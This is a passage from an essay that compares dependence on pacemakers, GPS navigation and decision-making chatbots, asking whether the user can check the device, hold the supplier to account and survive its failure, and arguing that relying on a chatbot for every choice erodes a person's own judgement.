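| Can he check it? | His clinic can | Yes, by road signs and the view | Barely, if he has no opinion of his own |
| Can he hold the supplier to account? | Largely, through regulators and courts | Only in part | Very little |
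| Can he survive its failure? | Perhaps not | Usually | For a day, certainly |

The pacemaker does badly on two of the four, yet hardly anyone would call it a harmful dependence. Without it the patient might be dead, so we should compare his life now with his life before the operation. His weak position is a reason for strict supervision. In 2017 the American regulator approved a software correction for about 465,000 pacemakers that a hacker might have been able to reprogram. The supervision still has gaps. When Karen Sandler, an American lawyer with an implanted defibrillator, asked manufacturers to let her see the software in such devices, they refused.

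Depending on satellite navigation is mostly harmless for a driver who could follow road signs if he had to, but some drivers may have lost that ability. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that, among 50 drivers, those who had used GPS most had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. Thirteen of the drivers came back three years later, and the heaviest users' spatial memory had declined most. That is a very small group, but the result fits what happened to Casner's pilots. Dependence on GPS is more serious for an ambulance driver in an unfamiliar city, who has no time to stop and read a map.

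Someone who asks a chatbot about every decision can close the account at any time, but he would then have to make decisions himself, which he may not have done for years. He also can't check the advice very well. Suppose the chatbot is right nine times in ten. If he could recognise half of its mistakes and never overruled good advice, he would make 95 good decisions in a hundred instead of 90. Once he stops forming his own opinions, he loses those five good decisions and can no longer notice if the chatbot gets worse. The company can change the model without asking him, and he would probably have to rely on the chatbot to judge whether the change mattered.

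The four questions don't cover what Danaher and Rousse are worried about. A man might be able to leave, check, complain and survive the machine's breakdown, and still have handed over everything he used to do for other people. The pacemaker takes over one task that he never performed by choice and leaves him to run the rest of his life, while the chatbot makes his choices for him. If he used the chatbot only for tax forms and train times, he might be no better at checking its answers, but he would still decide for himself to visit his brother.
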